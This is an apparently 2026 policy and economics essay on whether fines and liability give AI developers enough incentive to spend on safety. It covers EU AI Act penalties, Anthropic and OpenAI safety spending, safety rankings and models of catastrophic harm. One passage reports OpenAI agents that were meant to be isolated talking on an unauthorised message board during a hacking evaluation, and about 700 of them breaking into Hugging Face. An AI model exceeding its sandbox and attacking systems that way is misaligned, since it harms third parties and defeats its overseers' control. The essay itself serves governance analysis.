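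The Commission's power to withdraw a model also depends partly on fines, because a provider that refuses a request under Article 93 again faces a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover under Article 101. With a quarter of its sales in the EU, OpenAI would lose about $3.3 billion a year in revenue by leaving the market and risk a $393 million fine by staying. Few large companies would openly defy the Commission, though, because it could open further cases and many business customers would not want to buy a model that a regulator had tried to remove. A temporary restriction on one dangerous model may be more credible than a ban on everything a company sells, because the Commission could impose it without cutting off every customer.

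## What AI developers spend on safety, and what has moved it

AI developers publish very little about what they spend on safety, and they don't share a definition of what counts as safety spending. The available figures are for one week of computing at one company and the running cost of a monitoring system at another, plus a columnist's rough count of safety staff. These can't be combined into a budget. We can learn more from when two of the largest developers changed their safety practices, and whether a fine, a lawsuit or an accident came first.

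### The published figures

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has given the most direct figure. It estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development computing between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate appeared in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, whose main purpose was to help outsiders follow how fast AI is developing. The company said safety research usually needs less computing than training a leading model, so the share doesn't reflect its whole safety effort, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports. For example, a company must pay a researcher who spends a month reading transcripts of a model's behaviour, even though that work uses almost no computing.

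The 6 percent is hard to turn into dollars. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by the research group Epoch AI. To illustrate with two invented shares, if half of that went to research and the July week was typical, safety computing cost about $300 million that quarter. If a tenth went to research, it cost about $60 million.

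OpenAI's system for monitoring its riskiest work adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of whatever it covers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The total cost therefore depends on how much work the system covers, and a company that monitored a single small project could report the same 20 percent.

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people. A headcount leaves out the work that AI does. Anthropic has told investors that its models increasingly perform its research, including its safety research, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

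Outsiders can also count publications. *How much of AI labs research is safety* reports that safety's share of Anthropic's published research has clearly declined. But the share may have fallen only because the company began to publish more about its products.

These figures are shares of different things. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of what a company might disclose, in which the company uses 64 percent of its computing for research that makes models more capable, 4 percent for other research such as safety, and 4 percent for classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous uses. Most of the rest serves customers. This company could truthfully say that safety takes 4 percent of all its computing, 6 percent of its research computing, or, if it counts the classifiers, 8 percent of its computing.

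Deciding what counts as safety work is just as hard. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose standard categories but accept that the boundaries are fuzzy. They would rather count doubtful work as capabilities research, because companies may relabel their activities to get around a limit. A company that classified its own work would probably report a larger safety share than an auditor who followed their rule.

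These figures are rough, but they can be compared with expected fines. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), and $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The EU's maximum fine, 3 percent of revenue, would be about $1 billion on those nine months alone. If Anthropic had a 10 percent chance each year of paying a tenth of that, its expected fine would be about $10 million a year. Even the lower estimate of its spending on computing for safety, $60 million in a single quarter, is six times that.

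Anthropic therefore seems to spend more on safety than expected fines would justify, unless it greatly overestimates them. Some of the safety research also makes its products better, so conviction may not be the reason for the spending.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had pledged to stop building its AI tools if it believed that they had outgrown its ability to control them, according to Sarah Myers West, a director of the AI Now Institute, in the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that Anthropic removed this commitment from its safety policy on 24 February 2026. The company replaced it with regular risk reports, outside reviews in certain cases and a set of goals that it calls nonbinding. That same month, it raised $30 billion from investors, who valued it at $380 billion.

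Expected fines explain little of this. California's SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less, but its maximum fine of $1 million is trivial compared with the cost of a pause. A company that thought only about fines could have left its written promise in place and paid the fine if it broke it. Fear of lawsuits explains slightly more, since a broken written promise can help a plaintiff in court.

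Anthropic advertises its safety, but its own experience suggested that it could weaken the pledge without losing customers or investors. In October 2024 it had replaced some numerical thresholds in its policy with vaguer ones. SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, lowered the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9 and later to 1.7. Anthropic's valuation kept rising, no doubt mainly because its revenue did, so the lower rating can't have done it much financial harm.

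Competition would explain what happened, because a company that stops while its rivals continue may lose its customers and its best researchers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, and that some of the companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Because four rivals retreated from similar promises, a shared pressure is a more likely cause than a change of heart at one of them. New laws also applied to all four, but the fines were small or not yet enforceable.

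Conviction is almost impossible to test with this event, because sincere founders could have kept the promise or broken it. The simplest guess is that they would have kept it, but they might also have believed that stopping alone would hand the lead to a less careful company.

Anthropic's dispute with the US government is better evidence of conviction. The company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February, the same month Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic faced no fine for accepting the Pentagon's terms, yet it gave up the contract. The refusal may have pleased employees and some customers, but it is hard to explain as a way of avoiding penalties.

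### OpenAI pauses training after a break-in

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested on how well they could attack computer systems. The evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped some training for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its research systems. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on the newest models OpenAI planned to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold, though smaller ones continued. OpenAI also introduced the monitoring that adds 20 percent to computing costs, and said it wouldn't charge customers for this.

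Constantin attributes the decision to the break-in and to test results on 7 August from Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released. The results were so strong that OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

No regulator had fined or sued OpenAI over the break-in. The European Commission had gained the power to fine model providers only 16 days before OpenAI's announcement, and it sent its first requests for information six days after the announcement. The AI Act may not even cover an accident during testing.

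The cost of the monitoring also makes fines an unlikely explanation. Assuming a 10 percent chance of paying a tenth of the EU maximum, OpenAI's expected penalty was about $3.9 million a year. Even if monitoring removed this risk completely, it would save money only if the work it covered used less than about $20 million of computing a year. OpenAI's revenue is about $10 billion a quarter, so its riskiest research almost certainly uses more. If OpenAI expected to pay the full $393 million every year, the limit would be about $2 billion. Fines could therefore still explain the spending, but only if OpenAI greatly overestimated the risk.

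OpenAI had more reason to fear an order that kept its products off the market than a fine. The Future of Life Institute reports that after the US order to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, similar restrictions applied to OpenAI's Sol model. OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company, so it could reasonably expect the government to intervene again, and a suspension would cost it far more than a fine.

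Fear of lawsuits could explain why OpenAI repaired its systems after the break-in, and California did sue in November. It is a weaker explanation for the response to the Astra results, because nobody had been harmed and so there was no one to bring a lawsuit.

Customers may have mattered more here than the research on banks would suggest. Markets seem to care little when a company harms strangers, but this accident also revealed a problem with the product. A business that lets an AI agent into its own systems needs to know the agent will stay within its limits. An analyst at the investment research company Morningstar says such a failure could hurt investors through legal liability, tighter regulation, slower deployments and damaged trust among business customers (*Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*).

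If OpenAI had responded only to competition, it would not have paused. Anthropic said it saw no need to slow down, so OpenAI couldn't count on its main rival to wait. But the pause lasted only two weeks, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost its position as a result. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's third-quarter difficulties partly to how impressive Astra was.

Employees were another source of pressure. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in late July, more than 1,000 people who worked at frontier AI companies signed an open letter about slowing the development of automated AI research. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools a slowdown would require. OpenAI's managers may have shared their concerns or worried that researchers would leave.

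The pause is evidence against the claim that only fines matter, because OpenAI accepted a real setback after an accident and a worrying test result, without having paid a fine. The pause doesn't show which other pressure mattered most, since government orders, customers, staff and conviction all favoured more caution in the same few weeks.

### A ranking of nine developers

The companies' grades in the *AI Safety Index* are another way to test the law's effect. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine developers on 37 indicators. The scale runs from 0 to 4.3.

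| Company | Home of the parent company | Score | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | No |
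| Mistral | France | 0.33 | No |

Mistral came last, although it is based in the European Union, which has the strictest AI law. Its rank is weak evidence of how the threat of large fines affects safety, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, two months before the Commission could fine anyone under the rules for general-purpose models. The AI Act also covers foreign companies that offer their models in the EU, so OpenAI and Anthropic face the same 3 percent maximum as Mistral.

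The scores also depend heavily on what companies disclose. The five that answered the survey took the first five places, and the experts criticised Mistral for having no published safety framework. Mistral may do more about safety than it reveals. But it also performed poorly on safety benchmarks, and the experts complained that its leaders play down the most extreme risks, so secrecy probably doesn't explain its whole score. The institute graded practices rather than spending, so a company could earn a good grade cheaply by publishing documents it already had.

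The index is more informative about how companies prepared for the new laws. As American and European deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks. Some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions. The first four also weakened their promises to pause. A law that requires a published framework should have roughly this effect if companies do what an inspector can check and avoid promises that would be expensive to keep. A fuller framework does not always mean better safety practice. xAI published one but fell from fourth place to seventh, and the experts found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

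### What Anthropic tells investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic made public its plan to sell shares on the stock market. US law requires companies that do this to describe the risks to investors, and Anthropic's descriptions took up 93 of the 335 pages in its filing. In the earlier filing by SpaceX, which owns xAI, they took up 38 of more than 250 (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

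Anthropic describes losses close to those in the moderate reading, in which fines are one loss among several. A serious accident could expose it to liability, regulatory costs and a loss of customers' trust. Safety work could also weaken its competitive position, because the company may delay, restrict or cancel a release if its tests show a need for more work. In a passage Nolan quotes, Anthropic warns that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be unable to cover the harm from the worst accidents.

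Anthropic also told investors that a serious accident with any company's advanced AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation. If so, each developer's safety spending also protects its competitors. Even a company that weighed every loss it might suffer would then spend too little from the industry's point of view, much like the model supplier that Tsoy analysed.

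Anthropic warns that its concern for safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. The Pentagon already designated the company a national security risk after the dispute over surveillance and weapons. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and found that the government had retaliated against it, but an appeals court upheld the designation in September. The economic model of fines assumes that more care leads to smaller expected penalties. That assumption can fail if a government punishes a company for limiting how customers may use its models.

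This reveals little about why Anthropic spends money on safety. Lawyers draft risk factors to protect a company from lawsuits by disappointed investors, so they have good reason to mention every danger they can think of. Before the filing appeared, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* parodied the risk factors section with a warning that the company's products might cause the collapse of civilisation. Journalists could guess the contents accurately because these sections follow a predictable form.

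Anthropic also had reasons both to understate and to overstate its commitment to safety. Mowshowitz thinks it plays down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety because it wants to look like a normal business. But safety is also central to its brand, which gives it a reason to exaggerate. In their letter to investors, the founders call Anthropic "a deeply values-driven organization".

Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the company says little about the risks to everyone else. The description is fair, but the filing is meant to inform investors, who need to know about the firm's own losses. Expected harm to the public matters to them only if the firm has to pay for it.

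Anthropic's voting rules are better evidence than its list of risks, because they determine who can change the budget. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and against its public purpose. That purpose is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The founders will jointly control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can generally choose a majority of the directors.

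Unlike shareholders in the model by Admati and colleagues, outside shareholders will therefore find it hard to push managers towards riskier choices. This gives the founders more freedom to spend according to their convictions, but it doesn't guarantee that they will use it for safety. Anthropic and OpenAI also need to keep producing better models to justify valuations in the trillions, as Mills (2026) points out in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*.

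### Which reading fits, and what would test it

The strong reading, that fines alone determine safety spending, fits this record badly. OpenAI accepted delays and higher computing costs before anyone had fined it, and Anthropic's safety computing probably costs several times its expected penalty. The moderate reading, which also counts other losses, fits better. Companies changed their safety practices after an accident and a test result, and weakened their promises when competition made them expensive, while new legal duties seem to have produced mainly documents. But the moderate reading counts so many kinds of loss that it could explain almost any decision, and it still does not easily explain Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms.

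No one has tested the claim that AI companies spend too little on safety, and nobody knows how much harm another dollar of safety spending would prevent. Anthropic expects its published figures would change if the industry agreed to slow down, which suggests that competition affects how it divides its computing. But even if competition leads a company to spend less on safety, the amount may still be enough.

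Regular figures would allow a better test of whether fines change safety spending. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that developers regularly report how much computing they use for AI research, safety research and customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. The main aim is to make limits on AI development enforceable, but the reports would also show whether safety research's share of computing changes after a fine. Computing use is also one of the easier things to verify, as Anthropic notes in Wheatley (2026), *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

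Much safety work uses little computing, so in addition to their computing use, companies would have to report how many people work on safety, what they pay for outside testing, and how many days they delay a release for safety reasons. Monitoring and safeguards would need their own categories, so that a company couldn't raise its safety share by reclassifying work.

Even an auditor with good access may be unable to publish what it finds. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers. A safety budget should be less sensitive than research results, but a detailed breakdown could still reveal a company's plans to its rivals.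 Companies could avoid some of this problem by publishing only broad totals and letting auditors check the details in private.

With two years of such figures, researchers could use the first European fine against a model provider to test how much expected fines matter. If they matter a great deal, other developers should increase safety spending soon after the announcement, even though their models have become no more dangerous, and the companies with the largest European sales should increase it most. If spending rises only after accidents, or only when competitors spend more, fines are probably a minor influence. Budget documents from before and after the decision, like those that prosecutors obtained from TD Bank, would help show whether managers considered the fine.

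## Why a fine cannot match a catastrophe

The first European fine against an AI developer may show how companies react to penalties for ordinary violations. It would reveal much less about how to prevent a catastrophe. There is a general argument that no fine imposed after a catastrophe could give a developer enough reason to prevent one:

1. A firm cannot lose more than it owns.
2. After the worst events, there may be no court left to collect a penalty.
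3. Nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is, and developers and regulators disagree about it.
4. Catastrophes are so rare that firms have no record of penalties to learn from.
5. Therefore no harm-based penalty, which falls due only after harm has happened, can make a firm weigh the full harm.

Some of these premises are much stronger than others, and they apply to disasters of different sizes.

### A firm cannot lose more than it owns

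Becker's rule sets the fine as high as the harm requires. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines what happens when the offender cannot pay that much. Someone who owns $30,000 has no more reason to avoid an accident that creates a $100,000 debt than one that creates a $30,000 debt. In Shavell's model, people with very few assets take no care at all, and those with more assets take more.

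The limit also affects which activities a firm takes up. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The company may build the plant even if society would be better off without it, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

Industrial pollution provides evidence that firms behave like this. Under the US Superfund law, the EPA can charge polluters for cleaning up toxic sites. In 1998 the Supreme Court made it harder to collect those costs from the parent company of an insolvent subsidiary. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in regions where the decision narrowed parent companies' liability with plants in regions where courts already applied a narrow rule. In the five years after the decision, toxic ground pollution rose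 by 5 to 9 percent at the newly protected companies' plants relative to the others. Those plants also made 15 to 17 percent fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution, while their output did not change detectably. The effects came mostly from the less solvent subsidiaries, whose parents had gained the most protection.

A rise of 5 to 9 percent is modest, and the sites were far from catastrophes, but the study is good evidence that companies take less care when the law limits what they can lose. This may also matter for Google DeepMind and xAI, which belong to larger companies, because the most they can lose depends partly on whether a court could make the parent company pay.

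Two past disasters help show how large an accident would have to be before the limit mattered. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, according to *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025). Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November, according to *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion...* (The Business Times, 2026). OpenAI's latest target for its valuation was $1.25 trillion, according to *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026). Either company might survive a debt the size of Katrina's damage by selling new shares, though its value would probably fall steeply after such an accident. Neither could pay for a pandemic, since even their combined value would cover only about a sixth of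 the cost. Insurance could add something, but Anthropic has warned investors that insurers may be unable to cover the worst accidents.

### A $5 trillion accident

The policy writer Dean Ball imagines someone using an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic was worth about $800 billion at the time, so a lawsuit for the full amount would bankrupt it. Ball concludes that the company has little incentive to prevent such an attack. In *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, Baker (2026) replies that the incentive is considerable but too small, and calculates the shortfall.

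Baker assumes that the company can lose at most $400 billion, because much of its market value is goodwill that would disappear before it had paid out $800 billion. If the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, the expected harm is $500 million and the expected private loss is $40 million. Baker's results fit a model in which every $20 million of safety spending cuts the risk to a tenth of its previous level. With spending of x million dollars, the probability is then:

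p(x) = 0.0001 · 10^(−x/20)

As in the earlier worked example, the firm stops when another dollar of spending would save it only a dollar. It spends $13.3 million, which lowers the risk to about 1 in 46,000 and the firm's expected loss to $8.7 million. The best amount for society would be $35.2 million, which would lower the risk to about 1 in 576,000. The extra $21.9 million would prevent about $100 million of expected harm.

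At the firm's chosen budget, about $109 million of expected harm remains. Baker gives the figure as $122 million, which includes the $13.3 million the firm has spent.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. In the second row, the most Anthropic can lose is half its new valuation, and in the third, the harm is the cost of the pandemic.

| Assumption changed | Firm's budget | Best budget for society | Expected harm left at the firm's budget |
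|---|---|---|---|
| None | $13.3 million | $35.2 million | $109 million |
| The firm can lose $750 billion | $18.7 million | $35.2 million | $58 million |
| The accident does $16 trillion of harm | $13.3 million | $45.3 million | $347 million |
| The probability is 1 in 1,000 | $33.3 million | $55.2 million | $109 million |
| Cutting the risk tenfold costs $200 million | $0 | $152 million | $500 million |

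A tenfold increase in the probability raises both budgets by $20 million, so the gap between them doesn't change. As long as the firm spends something, the gap depends on how expensive it is to reduce the risk and on the ratio of the harm to the most the firm can lose, which is 12.5 in Baker's example. A company has more reason to be careful as it grows, but the gap narrows only if the company's value grows faster than the harm its products could do.

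The last row shows a more serious problem, which is that the firm gives up precautions altogether when they are expensive, although society would still gain from them. With Baker's other figures, the firm stops spending once a tenfold cut in risk costs more than about $92 million. Some spending would remain worthwhile for society until that cost reached about $1.15 billion.

Baker also considers the possibility that a dollar a company spends to comply with regulation does half as much good as one it spends on safety by choice. If that applies to everything beyond the first $13.3 million, the gap becomes more expensive to close. The best total for society rises to about $45 million, and twice as much expected harm remains.

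The example is more useful for showing how the gap arises than for judging any company's budget, because the amounts in it are not realistic. Anthropic probably spends more than $35 million on computing for safety research in a single quarter, so by Baker's figures it would already be spending too much. Cutting a catastrophic risk tenfold would probably cost more than $20 million.

### When no court can collect

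A fine might fail to deter even a firm with unlimited money. Becker's rule sets the fine at the harm divided by the probability of punishment. If a catastrophe destroys the courts or kills everyone, that probability is zero, so no fine is large enough.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil thinks liability should be the centrepiece of AI regulation. But Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability* that it would give developers too little reason to reduce a risk if the harm would be too great for any enforceable award to cover and no smaller accident was likely to come first. Smaller accidents matter because Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses. Even if courts still function after a disaster, they may be unable to collect, for example because the developer keeps its assets in another country.

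The premise that a catastrophe could stop courts from working applies only to the most extreme events, since courts kept working through the coronavirus pandemic, which killed more than 7 million people. But Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in scenarios so catastrophic that compensation would not be feasible.

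Human extinction could account for more expected harm than the cyberattack in Baker's example, even if it were 500 times less likely. US agencies often value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, the deaths of all 340 million or so Americans would be a loss of roughly $3,400 trillion, or 680 times the damage in Baker's example. Economists derive the $10 million from what people will pay to avoid small risks to themselves, so it may be a poor measure of the loss of a whole population. The comparison also depends on probabilities that nobody knows.

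### Disagreement about the probability

Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI vary widely. In a 2023 survey that Friedman cites, the median answer among more than 2,500 AI experts was 5 percent, and a tenth of them put it at 25 percent or more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated the risk at 10 to 25 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, puts it above 50 percent, while other prominent researchers, such as Yann LeCun, consider the concern overblown. These estimates are opinions that no one can check against past cases.

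Under a harm-based penalty, a firm pays for whatever damage it does, so the regulator doesn't need to estimate the probability of damage. The firm relies on its own estimate when it decides how much care to take. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) shows in a mathematical model that this can make the penalty ineffective, even if the firm could pay it in full.

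In their model, a developer can release a new algorithm to everyone at once or test it on a limited group first, then release it more widely or withdraw it. If the developer and the regulator hold the same beliefs about the danger, charging the developer for the harm it actually does to other people leads it to make the socially best decision at both stages. If the developer is more optimistic than the regulator, it expects a smaller bill and releases algorithms that the regulator would hold back. A developer that believes there is no danger expects to pay nothing and always releases.

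Suppose a release would earn a developer $100 million and an accident would do $20 billion of harm, which the developer could afford to pay (the figures are invented). The regulator thinks the chance of an accident is 1 percent, so it expects $200 million of harm and considers the release a mistake. The developer thinks the chance is 0.1 percent, so it expects to pay $20 million and goes ahead.

The regulator could correct for the developer's optimism by charging ten times the damage, but few firms could pay a $200 billion fine, and the regulator would have to know what the developer really believes. Guerreiro and colleagues find a similar problem with a tax that the developer pays in advance, based on the regulator's own estimate of the harm. Setting the tax correctly also requires knowing the developer's beliefs, and developers can lower their tax by pretending to be more worried than they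 are.

In the model, a regulator can instead reach the best outcome by deciding how many people may take part in a test, then using the results to permit or forbid a full release. This works whatever the developer believes, and even when the developer cannot pay for all the harm it might do.

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the regulator shares society's beliefs about the danger, and they judge every outcome by those beliefs, so their model does not cover a regulator who misjudges the danger. They also assume that a developer can withdraw an algorithm after a test without lasting effects. But a test can itself do harm, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one.

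They also assume that developers are never more pessimistic than society. This can hold even though Amodei's risk estimate is higher than the median expert's, because the belief that affects a release is about the company's own next model. An executive can be very worried about AI in general and still trust the company's own precautions.

### No record to learn from

A hospital can learn from other hospitals' breaches, and employers seem to have learned from OSHA's public criticism of a nearby workplace. AI developers would have to wait much longer to learn from another company's catastrophe. If five companies each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, they would cause one every 2,000 years on average.

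Years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence about the risk. If each of the five companies had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would still be a 95 percent chance of ten years without one. At 1 in 10,000, the chance would be 99.5 percent, so ten years without a catastrophe would barely help show which estimate was right. Managers might still take those years as a sign of safety, much as small fines seem to have reassured the parents in Haifa.

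This is probably the weakest of the four premises. A firm can read in a statute what it would owe after an accident, and it can learn about danger from tests and near misses. OpenAI paused some of its training after a break-in and a worrying test result, before anyone had fined it. The lack of a record makes it easier for managers to ignore a distant penalty, but they won't necessarily do so.

A fine cannot make a firm weigh the full harm of a catastrophe if that harm exceeds what the firm can pay. Differences in belief extend the problem to smaller harms. But the firm may still weigh a large part of the harm, and it may have reasons for caution other than penalties.

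### Ruin, fear and conviction

A company worth more than a trillion dollars has a lot to lose from bankruptcy, and in Baker's example the fear of it cuts the risk by more than three-quarters. But bankruptcy is equally bad for the company whether the accident does $400 billion of damage or $5 trillion. Weil points out in the magazine Noema that once the harm is large enough to bankrupt a firm, the firm has no further financial reason to care how much worse it gets.

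This matters most for precautions that make an accident smaller without making it less likely. Suppose an emergency shutdown system costs $10 million and would reduce the damage from $5 trillion to $1 trillion. If the chance of an accident is 1 in 10,000, the system would prevent $400 million of expected harm but save the company nothing, because the company would be bankrupt either way.

Competition weakens the fear of ruin further, because falling behind can also ruin a company. Suppose a delay would eliminate the risk of a catastrophe, and losing to a competitor would cost the company the same $400 billion. The delay would be a bad choice for the company if it raised the chance of losing to a competitor by more than 1 in 10,000. Firms already close to ruin may be the hardest to deter. Akey and Appel found that the increase in pollution came largely from plants whose parent companies were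 near financial distress or already had environmental debts.

Executives have a more personal reason for caution, because a large enough catastrophe would kill them and their families too. Neither bankruptcy law nor the collapse of the courts would protect them from that, so this fear could deter them where penalties fail. Guerreiro and colleagues model a version of this fear, in which the developer suffers from the algorithm's side effects like any other household. The developer is still too willing to release algorithms, because it counts only its own share of the harm. In a country of a million households, it would tolerate side effects about a million times worse than a regulator who counted everyone's share would.

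Fear of death can be a weak deterrent when the risk is small. Even an executive who valued their own life at $10 billion, a thousand times the figure US agencies use, would pay only $1 million to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, which is little compared with a large stake in a trillion-dollar company. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) makes the same point about people who care unusually much about humanity's future. If the executive thought the risk was 10 percent, however, they would pay $1 billion to avoid it, so personal fear should have much more influence on people who think the risk is high.

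A race between companies also weakens this motive, because an executive who stops is safer only if the others stop too. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that the economist Charles Jones describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Each company reasons that the danger will arrive whether or not it slows down, and that it may develop AI more safely than its rivals. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said he had held back on AI and humanoid robots for years, but decided he would "rather be a participant" once he realised they were coming anyway.

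Some founders also care about the harm itself. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms suggests that conviction can sometimes outweigh money. This is a good objection to the claim that only penalties determine safety spending, but it doesn't justify harm-based penalties, because a founder who would prevent a catastrophe out of conviction would do so without a fine.

Conviction isn't a dependable replacement either. A founder who cares deeply but underestimates the danger will still spend too little. One who fears a reckless competitor may decide that staying ahead is the responsible choice. And if companies differ in their beliefs, the most optimistic will tend to release a dangerous model first, and the convictions of the others can't prevent the resulting accident.

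### What society should spend

Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, starts from the value of the lives at stake, whereas Baker's example starts from one company's possible losses. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the United States produces per person in a year. Jones also notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output during the coronavirus pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 percent.

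What people would pay to remove a risk is only part of the answer, because spending may not remove much of it. If s is the share of income that society spends on reducing the risk, Jones's condition for the best share is:

s/(1 − s) = η · δ · V

Here δ is the probability of extinction, and V is the value of a person's remaining life divided by what that person consumes in a year. The remaining term, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones first tries cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1 percent for δ and 180 for V. Their product is 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8 percent of its income.

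Jones then builds a fuller model in which extra spending becomes less effective as the total grows. In the main case, the risk of extinction at the end of ten years is 1 percent, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's national output would remove half of the avoidable part. The optimal spending is then 15.8 percent of output every year, even if people place no value on future generations.

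Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best share of output to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did too little to reduce it. By Gilson's figures, 1 percent of US output is more than $310 billion a year.

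No harm-based penalty could make a company spend that much. A company that could lose at most $750 billion and faces a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe over ten years has an expected private loss of $7.5 billion. It would spend no more than about $750 million a year on safety, even if that removed the risk completely. Jones's 1 percent of output is more than 400 times that amount. It is also almost three times the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, based on their revenue of about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the two companies couldn't finance it from sales.

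Jones's benchmark is nearly 9,000 times the $35.2 million of spending that would be best for society in Baker's example, mainly because the two assume very different risks and costs. Baker's probability of 1 in 10,000, if it applied every year, would add up to about 0.1 percent over a decade. At that risk, with the other inputs unchanged, optimal spending in Jones's model is zero. It is positive in Baker's example because $20 million removes nine-tenths of the danger, whereas in Jones's main case a year's national output removes only a quarter of it.

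Nobody has measured how much safety spending reduces the risk of extinction, so Jones's percentages are best read as showing that even a 1 percent risk can justify very large sums. They don't show that the world could usefully spend $310 billion next year, when there are still few experienced safety researchers. But even if the best amount is uncertain, there is a gap between private and social incentives at any risk high enough to justify spending.

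### Fines for missing precautions

The argument so far applies to penalties imposed only after harm occurs. Shavell found that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, because a firm that takes proper care avoids liability entirely instead of just lowering its chance of having to pay.

In Baker's example, suppose the law defines proper care as spending $35.2 million on safety. A careless company would spend $13.3 million and expect to lose another $8.7 million. That total of $22 million is less than $35.2 million, so the company would still choose to be careless. It would switch to proper care if it had about $1.8 trillion to lose, which is far less than the $5 trillion of harm.

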